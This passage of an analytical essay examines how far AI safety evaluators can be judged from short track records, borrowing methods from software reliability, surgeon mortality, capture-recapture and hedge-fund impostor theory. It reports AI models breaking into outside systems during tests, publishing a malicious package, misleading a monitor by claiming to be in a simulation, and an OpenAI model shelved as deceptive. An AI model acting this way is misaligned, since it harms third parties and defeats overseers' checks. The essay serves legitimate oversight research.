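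Combining several imperfect evaluators may help less than their individual miss rates suggest, because they may miss the same systems. If two evaluators each miss 10% of dangerous systems and their misses are independent, a dangerous system has only a 1% chance of getting past both. Aviation engineers hoped for the same benefit from having separate teams write the same program, but the benefit was much smaller than independence would imply. In the best-known experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure is a sign that the input is difficult and that the next version may fail too. A model that can recognise tests is a difficult input in this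 sense, since it could fool two honest evaluators in the same way. The chance of a dangerous system getting past both could then be anywhere up to 10%.

A long clean record cannot establish that the checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If two actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers could easily conclude that the versions were independent.

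Both papers are about what people can demonstrate, not what they can build. A program might meet the billion-hour standard, and an evaluator might be almost infallible, without anyone being able to know it. Some regulators have responded by refusing to rely on claims of very high reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants then needed separate safety mechanisms to provide any further reliability required.

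Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which makes the role of prior belief easier to inspect. Assessors state one belief they can defend, rather than a complete prior, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief.

Suppose an assessor believes there is a 50% chance that an evaluator never issues a false assurance about some danger, and assumes nothing else about its failure rate. After 20 clean results, the worst case consistent with that belief puts the other 50% of the prior probability on a failure rate of about 6%, which is high enough to matter but low enough that 20 clean results remain plausible. The chance that the next assurance is false is then at most 1.35%, well below the 4.5% from a uniform prior. For an assessor who began 90% sure, the upper bound would be about 0.2%.

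Believing that an evaluator never gives false assurance is a strong assumption, though. If an assessor claims only to be 90% sure that the false-assurance rate is no more than 1%, her worst case is 1.2% after 20 clean results, and no number of further clean results will bring it below 1%. The method can therefore draw a stronger conclusion from a short record when the starting belief is strong, but somebody still has to justify that belief. The complaint about conservative figures also applies here, because a regulator who used worst cases to choose between two evaluators would tend to favour the one with the longer record, whether or not it was better.

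### Telling a good evaluator from a mediocre one

A regulator may only need to know which of two evaluators is better, not their exact failure rates. But if evaluator A gives false assurances at a rate of about 0.2% and B at about 1%, a record of 20 clearances with no false assurances raises the probability that the record is A's only from 50% to 54%.

One failure in those 20 is much stronger evidence. Such a record is about 4.3 times as probable from B as from A, so a regulator who began with even odds should now put the chance that the evaluator is A at 19%. The evaluator would need almost 200 further clean clearances to cancel that failure. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the regulator's verdict depend heavily on one event. A would give at least one false assurance in 20 about 4% of the time through bad luck alone, and the calculation assumes that everyone agrees the evaluator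 was responsible for the failure.

If the regulator instead wants to compare the two records directly, she can work out in advance how long they must be. Two choices determine the answer. One is the significance level, usually 5%, which is the chance of announcing a difference between two evaluators that are equally good. The other is power, the chance of detecting a difference that is real, and 80% is customary. These correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

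n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 − 0.002)² ≈ 1,460

Each evaluator therefore needs about 1,460 clearances, of which about three should be false for A and about fifteen for B. The formula is a little rough with so few failures, but it gives the right scale. METR issued its six public assurances over about 13 months, and at that pace it would reach 1,460 in roughly 260 years. Telling A from C, which does nothing, would take about 520 clearances each.

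### Surgeons and hospitals with no deaths

In June 2013, England's National Health Service began a large-scale attempt to judge people by rare failures. It published death rates for individual surgeons, hoping to help patients choose better ones and to expose poor performers. Kate Walker and colleagues checked whether surgeons did enough operations for this to work. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) summarises their results.

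Heart surgeons did around 100 procedures a year, but surgeons operating for bowel cancer typically did about 10. That caseload would have had to be ten times larger for a year's results to identify even six in ten of the truly poor bowel cancer surgeons. With three years of data, about three-quarters of surgeons did enough heart or hip fracture operations to meet that standard, compared with 17% for bowel cancer operations and 9% for operations to remove the gullet or stomach. Five years of data raised the last two figures only to about a third. Walker worried that this would lead to "false complacency", with patients taking an unremarkable death rate as evidence of a competent surgeon.

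In *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) repeated the exercise with the health service's published figures. The median surgeon had 55 colon cancer operations on record over three years, and 3% of patients died within 90 days. A surgeon whose patients died at three times that rate would have had about a 20% chance of standing out. Raising the chance to 90% would take more than 200 operations. For thyroid surgery, where about 0.08% of patients die in hospital, a surgeon with five times the normal death rate would probably retire before anyone had enough data to notice. Across all six procedures, every surgeon but one was rated acceptable in the published figures. One would expect roughly this result whether all the surgeons were good or quite a few were not.

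A clean record can even suggest the opposite of the truth. In *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*, Dimick and Welch (2008) used American Medicare data on five risky operations. For each operation, they identified the hospitals where no patient had died between 1997 and 1999 and looked at what happened there in 2000.

| Operation | Death rate in 2000, hospitals with no deaths in 1997–99 | Death rate in 2000, other hospitals |
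|---|---|---|
| Coronary bypass | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm repair | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Colon cancer resection | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Lung cancer resection | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Pancreatic cancer resection | 11.2% | 8.7% |

For the first four operations, the difference was small enough to be chance. For pancreatic cancer, the zero-death hospitals did 29% worse after adjustment. The medical news outlet MDedge reported a likely reason, which is that these hospitals had done fewer of all five operations. At a death rate of 8.7%, a hospital that does ten pancreatic operations has a 40% chance of having no deaths, and one that does fifty has a chance of about 1%. The zero-death hospitals were therefore mostly hospitals with little practice.

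Ranking AI evaluators by their failures could lead to the same mistake. B has an 82% chance of having no failures after 20 clearances, while A has a 36% chance after 500. A registry that put evaluators with no failures at the top would often rank B above A, even though A is more reliable and has more experience.

### What better statistics can rescue

Medical statisticians have several tools for making comparisons like these fairer. The tools help with different problems, but none can add information missing from a short record.

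**Case mix** is the difference in difficulty between the cases that different people handle. Duke Health described a study of coronary bypass surgery in which hospitals that did few operations tended to treat higher-risk, more urgent patients, so comparing raw death rates would have been unfair to them. Suppose that evaluator A reviews only frontier models, 5% of which are dangerous, and misses 10% of the dangerous ones. Evaluator B reviews simpler products, 0.5% of which are dangerous, and misses half of the dangerous ones. If both clear everything that is safe, about 0.5% of A's clearances will be false, compared with about 0.25% of B's, so A will look twice as bad despite being the better evaluator.

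Hospitals account for differences between their patients through risk adjustment. They use each patient's age, illness and so on to predict how many deaths an average hospital would have had, then compare the actual number with the prediction. The same method can make it fair to compare AI evaluators with different clients, provided that somebody can predict how likely each system was to be dangerous. But that is roughly the prediction the evaluators are there to make. A registry could at least record how capable each system was and refuse to compare evaluators whose clients are very different.

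**Funnel plots** account for differences in the number of cases. They plot each provider's failure rate against its number of cases, with limits around the average that show how far rates would usually vary by chance alone. The limits narrow as the number of cases grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If the average false-assurance rate were 1%, an evaluator with one failure in 20 clearances would have a raw rate of 5% but still fall within the usual 95% limits. An evaluator with no failures would need about 370 clearances to fall below them.

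A funnel therefore protects small evaluators from unfair blame and unearned praise, but nearly all of them fall inside it. It also depends on the quality of the risk adjustment. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, notes that risk adjustment is inevitably imperfect, and that allowing for this stops the funnel from narrowing indefinitely. Past some point its edges run roughly parallel, and extra cases add little precision to the comparison.

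**Shrinkage** moves each evaluator's failure rate towards the average, especially when the record is short. Suppose that evaluators give false assurances 1% of the time on average, and that this average counts as much as 200 clearances. An evaluator with one failure in 20 clearances then gets an estimate of 1.4% instead of 5%, and one with no failures in 20 gets 0.9% instead of zero. With no failures in 1,000 clearances, the estimate is 0.17%. These are much better guesses than the raw rates, and American reports on hospital outcomes have used the technique.

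Adjusting short records towards the average has two drawbacks. The first is that a bad evaluator with a short record also moves towards the average, where nobody will notice it. The second is that the weight of 200 would be a guess. Statisticians estimate this weight for hospitals from how much hospitals really differ, but METR supplies most of the public record on AI, so there is no population of evaluators to estimate it from.

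**Sequential monitoring** updates the comparison after every case. Heart surgeons have used charts that keep a running total of the difference between expected and observed deaths, so that a run of bad results shows up early. Harrison and colleagues prefer this to one-off analyses of past results, but warn that it leads to more reviews of surgeons who are performing normally.

Updating the odds after each case would let a regulator judge an evaluator sooner, though she would still need hundreds of cases. Suppose she wants to decide whether an evaluator is an A or a B, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. If she fixes the number of cases in advance, she needs about 900 clearances. If she updates the odds after each clearance and stops when they reach 19 to 1 in favor of either, she needs on average about 400 when the evaluator is a B and about 570 when it is an A. She must choose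 the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who keeps checking a record and stops when it looks bad will eventually judge a good evaluator to be bad after a chance run of bad results.

Statistics this weak can still help a regulator decide where to look. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe a shift in Britain towards "risk-based" regulation, which tries to target inspections and reduce the burden of collecting data. A regulator can respond to an odd result by sending an inspector to find out what happened, without treating the result as a finding of incompetence. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary visit. An AI regulator could likewise treat one apparent false assurance as a reason to examine the evaluator's methods.

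### Why the AI record is shorter than it looks

The calculations above treat each assurance as independent, but METR's assurances are not. Five of the six concern Anthropic alone, and those five cover only three groups of models, because METR reviewed Opus 4.6 for two different risks and later did the same with the July 2026 models. If Anthropic's training happens to make its models harmless, all five assurances will be correct regardless of how good METR's methods are.

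Successive models from one developer often share training data, methods and safeguards, so they tend to share flaws or the absence of flaws. Suppose B's 20 clearances cover four families of five closely related models, and within each family either every clearance is false or none is. B then has only four chances to go wrong. Its probability of a clean record rises from 82% to 96%, while A's rises from 96% to 99%. A clean record is now only 1.03 times as likely from A as from B, which moves even odds to 51%.

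Accounting for clustering can also favour the evaluator. One flaw that runs through a family could make five assurances false at once, and counting them as five separate mistakes would exaggerate how unreliable the evaluator is. The incidents at Irregular raise the same counting problem.

The models also keep changing. Littlewood and Strigini considered how far a company's past products should raise confidence in its next one. If each product is an independent trial of the same method, and nothing is known beforehand about the method's success rate, then after n successes the next product has only an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding, which is Laplace's rule again. They thought that treating the products this way was probably too optimistic. The argument works only when the new product closely resembles the old ones, and software engineers had no way to measure how similar they were.

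AI evaluators lack one too, and their cases differ greatly. METR's May 2026 verdict on automated research covered a model that seemed unable to do such work in key fields, while its November verdict covered models that had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Correctly judging a model that lacks a dangerous capability is weak evidence that an evaluator will correctly judge one that might have it.

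A reader could allow for this by giving older cases less weight. If each case counts half as much as the one after it, the weights, starting from the latest case, are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next assurance is false never falls below 25%, even after a thousand clean ones. If each case counts 90% as much as the one after it, the total approaches 10 and the chance levels off at about 8%. The discount rates are invented, and the uniform prior is too pessimistic here, as before. But when cases go out of date, there is a limit to what a record can prove, however long it gets.

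Evaluators also change, often for good reasons. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic added a new kind of hacking exercise to its audits. The revised audits are probably better, but the earlier results came from a somewhat different process. Littlewood and Strigini had the same difficulty with repaired software. A fix can introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence in it except to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

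## Why are failures missed, late or hard to pin on the evaluator?

The upper limit of 14% after 20 clean assurances holds only if every false assurance is discovered. People overlook some failures, find others months later, and disagree about who should have caught them. Developers also decide not to release some dangerous systems, which then never fail in public, and keep some of the evaluators' findings confidential. These obstacles mostly make an evaluator's record look cleaner than it should, but some also hide the evaluator's successes.

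### Failures that nobody finds

Anthropic's search of its own tests shows how easily a count can come out too low. AI agents carried out the search in July and counted three incidents, but the search left out a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic explains that staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR's investigation, and that it contained the fourth incident, the January break-in. Anthropic corrected its count only because an outside evaluator needed the files.

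The wider scan of 481 million transcripts had two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second.

Ecologists have a method, called capture-recapture, for estimating how many animals they have not seen. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and check how many of the next catch carry marks. The method also works for incidents. Suppose one search finds 10 incidents and a second, independent search finds 8, including 4 of the original 10. The second search seems to find about 40% of whatever is there, so its 8 incidents should be about 40% of the total:

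total ≈ 10 × 8 / 4 = 20

The two searches found 14 different incidents between them, which leaves about six undiscovered.

Anthropic knew of four incidents before the wide scan, and the scan found all four and nothing new of similar severity. The formula gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which suggests that none are missing, but four incidents are too few to be sure. A scan that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the total could be roughly eight.

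A larger problem is that the searches were not independent. AI agents carried out the first and Claude did the reviewing in the second, so an incident that misled one would probably mislead the other. Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors in a similar way. The people who designed the wide scan also knew what the four incidents looked like.

Suppose there are 20 incidents, 10 obvious and 10 well disguised, and each of two searches finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the disguised ones. Each search then finds 10 on average, and about 8 of these appear in both. The formula gives a total of about 12. Together the searches have found nearly 12 different incidents, so the investigators would conclude that they had found almost all of them, even though about eight were still hidden.

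A second search is more useful if people with different methods, such as the victims, do it. But the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and the formula divides by zero when two lists have no incident in common. Anthropic reported in July that PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious package, automatically removed it after about an hour. Apparently nobody connected the package to an AI model until Anthropic read its own transcripts.

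In August, METR wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a fuller update. Anthropic's initial scan missed one incident in four, so METR's may also have missed incidents.

A clean record is weaker evidence when some failures are missed. If p is the true rate of false assurances and only a share s of them surfaces, the chance of n clean results is (1 − sp)^n. The upper limit on p is then the limit calculated as if every failure surfaced, divided by s.

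| Share of false assurances that surface | 95% upper limit after 20 clean assurances | Clean assurances needed to rule out a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 299 |
| Half | 28% | 598 |
| A quarter | 56% | 1,197 |
| A tenth | No limit | 2,995 |

If only a tenth of failures surface, 20 clean results are compatible with an evaluator whose every assurance is false. Hidden failures also make evaluators harder to compare. If half of failures are hidden, 20 clean results are only 1.08 times as likely from Evaluator A as from Evaluator B, down from about 1.2 when none are hidden. Nobody knows what share of AI system failures surface, and it surely differs between a break-in that leaves no visible damage and a catastrophe.

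### Failures that surface late

Anthropic discovered the January break-in about seven months after it happened. By then the company had built Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 and had largely moved on from the model involved.

Statisticians call an observation censored when they stop watching before the event they are studying has happened. If an evaluator cleared a system two months ago and nothing has gone wrong, we know only that the assurance has held for two months. Counting that assurance as a success gives it the same weight as one that has held for two years.

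Suppose half of all false assurances surface within seven months, half of the remainder in the next seven, and so on. The seven-month figure is only illustrative, because it rests on one incident. METR's first public assurance was 13 months old in early December 2026, so if it were false, there would be a 72% chance that the public knew by then. For the November assurance, the chance would be only 9%. The chances for all six of METR's assurances add up to about 2.5, so the six count as about two and a half fully tested ones. Allowing for this delay raises the upper limit on METR's false-assurance rate from 39% to nearly 90%.

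People would presumably notice a catastrophe faster than a quiet break-in, but the harm can come late. A model that poisoned its successor's training data might cause damage long after its developer had retired it, and an observer would need to watch the later models to find out.

Replacing models quickly also makes weak evaluators look more reliable. Suppose a dangerous system typically takes 12 months to fail, but B's clients retire each model after six. Only about 29% of B's false assurances would lead to a failure while the model was in use. Out of 1,000 systems, B's ten false assurances would produce about three visible failures. If A's clients kept their models for many years, A's two false assurances would produce about two, so the two evaluators' records would look almost the same.

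Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, can correct for some of this. For each month of an assurance's age, the analyst divides the failures at that age by the number of assurances still under observation. A recent assurance then counts only for the months it has lasted. The method assumes that systems leave observation for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are. A developer that withdraws a model because it has begun to look dangerous breaks this assumption, because the systems most likely to fail then leave the data just before they would have failed.

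### Warnings that leave no outcome

Some systems never enter the data because their developers decide not to release them. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

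The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will learn what it would have done. OpenAI's testers may have prevented serious harm or been too cautious, and in either case outsiders see a warning followed by no harm. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November doesn't show which is true, because that is a different model.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. One of their main examples was bail, where the outcomes, or "labels", exist only for defendants whom judges chose to release before trial. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the judge can't learn whether that person would have committed a crime or failed to appear in court.

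An evaluator's warnings are harder to verify when developers act on them. Evaluator A correctly warns about 18 of the 20 dangerous systems. If developers hold back all 18, no failures follow its warnings. An evaluator that warned about 18 harmless systems chosen at random would have the same record of warnings, and only failures among the systems it cleared would show that it was worse. If developers instead released the 18 systems A warned about, the resulting failures would publicly show that A was right.

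Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial remedy for courts. It works when judges differ in strictness and receive cases roughly at random. The most lenient judges release many defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, and the later conduct of those defendants is evidence about the stricter judges' decisions. A similar comparison for AI would need many similar systems, assigned at random to developers with different release standards. But there are only a few frontier developers, and each decides whether to release its own models.

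Delays cause a milder version of the problem. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Its requests for more information delayed other models. The group notes the lack of detail about when and why these delays happened. If OpenAI fixed those models before releasing them, their later behaviour is little evidence of whether the earlier versions were dangerous.

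### Whose failure was it?

Even an obvious failure may not be the evaluator's fault. The model may have behaved badly, the developer's safeguards may have been weak, or the test environment may have been insecure. The danger may also have been outside what the evaluator agreed to examine, or the developer may have changed the system after the evaluation.

The break-ins during Irregular's tests involved several of these at once. The test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and it believes the filters on a later product, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the first three incidents. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, whereas METR's March verdict covered only the finished model's risk of catastrophic sabotage.

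Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. But a model that stopped as soon as it saw signs of the real internet would also have prevented most of the harm. When removing either of two causes would have been enough to prevent a failure, there is no single correct way to divide the blame between them.

#### Anthropic's revised diagnosis

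Anthropic's own view of the cause changed within six weeks. On 30 July, it judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) Anthropic relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped on its own.

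By September Anthropic had tested that explanation by restarting the models from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single outputs from the incident without the context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The internal research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop during the incident may have been luck.

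Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said. Its first analysis was worse because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The company searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

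The January incident is even harder to classify because both the test and the model contributed to it. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model had disabled its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from doing so. It then broke into an outside system and stopped only when its computing budget ran out. In 87% of its reasoning it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, and in only 1% did it consider that they might belong to someone else.

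Because of these revisions, a count of the alignment failures that Anthropic's audits had missed would have been zero on 30 July and perhaps four in September, although all the incidents had already happened by 30 July. METR's independent investigation could change the count again.

#### A counterfactual test

To decide whether a miss should count against an evaluator, one can ask whether a competent evaluator with the same access and time would have found the problem, though the answer is usually a probability rather than a clear yes or no.

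If the access could reveal every danger of the relevant kind, A would miss 10% of them and B 50%. A miss would be five times as likely from B, so it would count heavily against the evaluator. If the access could reveal only one such danger in five, A would miss 82% and B 90%. A miss would then be only 1.1 times as likely from B, so it would be almost worthless as evidence about skill.

By this standard, the open internet connection in Irregular's tests was a clear miss. Checking whether a supposedly sealed machine can reach the internet is a basic precaution, and both Irregular and Anthropic could have done it. In its March review, by contrast, METR had no real chance of finding the January transcript, because it was in a set that Anthropic itself overlooked until August.

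Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 before release is more debatable, but it was probably a partial miss. The company had full access to the model and had already seen an earlier one, Mythos Preview, recklessly search a system for users' credentials. Once it knew what to look for, it built a simulation that brought out the behaviour in most trials, so the audit could have found the behaviour with that test. It is less certain that a competent team would have thought of the test beforehand, and hindsight makes the idea seem more obvious than it was.

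By the same reasoning, nobody should blame an evaluator that saw only OpenAI's finished model for missing the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research makes this point and adds that some of the most severe risks may come from a company's internal use of a model, and that many depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but the timing of the incident is reason enough not to blame the evaluator in this case.

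Poor access only partly excuses an evaluator, however. An evaluator that knows it has seen too little can decline to give an assurance or state what it could not check. If it gives an unqualified assurance anyway and the system fails, it has misjudged the limits of its own evidence.

### What evaluators may not publish

Developers have begun to let some evaluators work inside their offices, so evaluators should less often be able to cite lack of access as an excuse for missing a failure. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

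*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's agreements give evaluators narrower access than Anthropic's and add some other restrictions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out Apollo's terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers them in more detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) describes the third agreement in the table.

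| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Employee-like, for six staff | Scoped, for six staff over four months | Selected models, tests and transcripts, for six weeks |
| **What the developer may remove** | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
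| **Further limits** | Not announced | No information from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **What the evaluator may disclose about the limits** | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

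Developers have legitimate reasons for confidentiality. Anthropic says some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It told METR that its November redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their content.

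According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But it means a count of published findings is always somewhat out of date, and readers may first hear of a problem when the developer can already call it solved.

Critics object more to the access than to the redactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. She thinks employees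 matter because they point out what outsiders miss. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The limits may also prevent a clear verdict. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo could end the pilot without a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would be honest, but nobody could later judge it right or wrong.

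Confidentiality makes AI systems look safer than they are, because the public does not hear about some of the dangers that evaluators find. Under the restriction on Transluce, for example, its public report will leave out a dangerous model that OpenAI keeps for internal use and cover only models that OpenAI considered fit to release.

Confidentiality has a less predictable effect on an evaluator's reputation, because it can hide good work as well as mistakes. If developers kept secret every danger that A and B found in the worked example, the public would see only 982 clearances from A and 990 from B, and would lose the clearest evidence that A is better.

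The right to say that a redaction mattered helps readers know when to be cautious, but they still cannot check the reasoning behind the verdict. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's board, so the committee will be able to judge the quality of Transluce's work much better than the public can.

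## Can an evaluator without skill build a good record?

Outsiders who can't see an evaluator's evidence have to judge it by its record, but an evaluator with no skill can build a good one. Evaluator C, which clears every system without testing it, has a 67% chance of having no visible mistakes after 20 cases and a 36% chance after 50.

C can also improve its odds without learning anything about AI. If it seeks out clients with simple products, only 0.5% of which are dangerous, its chance of a clean record over 20 cases rises to 90%. After a highly visible failure, its owners can close the firm and open another under a new name. C could also be acting in good faith. A team that believed in a worthless test, and cleared every product because the test never found anything, would have the same record.

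### Oz's hedge fund

Fund managers can hide a lack of skill in a similar way. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, invented a manager called Oz, who has no talent for investing but promises to beat government bonds by 10% a year. He starts with $100 million from investors and does the following each year:

1. He sells about 111 contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% probability happens by the end of the year, such as a very large rise in the stock market. Buyers pay the fair price of $100,000 per contract.
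2. He puts the investors' money and the buyers' payments into government bills that earn 4%, so he can always pay what he owes.
3. If the event doesn't happen, the fund ends the year at about $115.5 million, and investors gain 11.2% after fees. If it does happen, Oz pays out $111 million and the investors keep about $4.5 million.

Oz has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of getting through five years without a collapse. If he does, investors who look only at his returns will see five excellent years. His expected fees over the five years exceed $19 million.

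Foster and Young prove a general version. Let x be the factor by which a manager beats the benchmark in a given year, so that 1.03 means doing 3% better. A manager with no skill can match any series of such results over T years with probability

1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

A fund manager without skill can build a good record by selling contracts that wipe out the fund with probability 1 − 1/x. In a year when he doesn't have to pay out, the income from the contracts multiplies the fund by x. On average he adds nothing, but if x is less than 2, he is more likely to make a gain than to lose the fund.

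| Annual return above the benchmark | Not exposed after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

The theorem also shows that if investors never take money back from a manager, the impostor's expected fees are at least as high, relative to the fund's expected returns, as those of a manager who delivers the same series of returns with certainty. Reporting returns daily instead of yearly doesn't change the impostor's odds of being exposed.

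Penalties that deter impostors also drive away skilled managers. Suppose investors require a deposit, which the manager loses if the fund collapses. A manager who can beat the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years could invest that deposit herself and earn an extra 34 cents on each dollar, so she will want a fee of at least 34 cents per dollar of deposit. An impostor has a 74% chance of collecting the fee and a 26% chance of losing the deposit, so he breaks even at the same fee. In a later version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) conclude that postponing bonuses or clawing them back won't solve the problem unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies.

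C's record, like Oz's, looks good because a rare loss hasn't happened yet. But Oz can choose almost any odds he likes by selling different contracts, while C can change its odds only by choosing its clients. C is also harder to expose, because a false assurance may never come to light, whereas Oz's investors notice when their money disappears.

Penalties should work better on evaluators than on fund managers, because a skilled evaluator, unlike a skilled manager, has no obvious way to profit from her skill by investing the deposit herself. Suppose, using invented figures, that evaluators earn $100,000 per system and pay $6 million for each false assurance. Over 1,000 systems, evaluator C earns $100 million and owes $120 million, while evaluator A earns the same amount but owes only $12 million, which leaves $88 million to pay for its testing. However, C will on average have earned only $5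 million by its first false assurance, so it may be unable to pay the penalty unless it has posted a deposit or bought insurance. Also, if only a tenth of false assurances are discovered, the penalty has to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

### An expert who knows the test

A regulator might instead ask evaluators for probabilities and check them against what happens. Economic theorists have studied whether any such check can expose an expert who knows nothing. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) models the problem with an expert, Bob, and a tester, Alice. Before each period, Bob states the probability that some event will happen, and Alice then sees whether it does.

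Alice could start with a simple averaging test. She adds up Bob's forecasts, subtracts the number of events, and divides by the number of periods. If the result is far from zero after a reasonable time, she rejects him. Bob can pass without knowing anything. He forecasts 50% when his forecasts so far add up to exactly the number of events, 0% when they add up to more, and 100% when they add up to less. The table applies this strategy to five AI systems, one of which causes a serious incident.

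| System | Bob's forecast | Incident? | Forecasts minus incidents, running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0% | No | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0% | Yes | −0.5 |
| 4 | 100% | No | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0% | No | +0.5 |

The running total of Bob's errors stays half a unit from zero whatever happens, so his average error after 100 systems is only 0.5%. His forecasts are still useless, because he gave the dangerous system no chance of causing an incident and then said the next one was certain to cause one.

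A calibration test is stricter and would catch this strategy. It checks whether events that Bob gave a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for his other forecasts. But Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can also pass calibration tests by picking his forecasts partly at random.

Olszewski and Sandroni prove that better tests of this kind have the same weakness. Suppose a test uses only the results so far and the forecasts Bob made along the way, and passes a true expert at least 95% of the time, whatever process generates the events. If Bob knows the test, he can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, however the events turn out, even if he knows nothing about them.

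The proof treats the test as a game between Bob and Nature, which chooses the events. If Bob knew the probabilities Nature was using, he could announce them and pass 95% of the time, because the test rarely rejects correct probabilities. He therefore has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies. A minimax theorem from game theory then implies that he has a single randomised strategy that does about equally well against all of them, and he can use it without knowing anything about Nature.

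Olszewski and Sandroni's result covers tests that reject a bad expert at some finite point. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends it to all "Borel" tests of an infinite sequence of forecasts and results, a class that includes practically any rule a regulator could write down. A tester who makes no assumptions therefore can't solve the problem by waiting longer.

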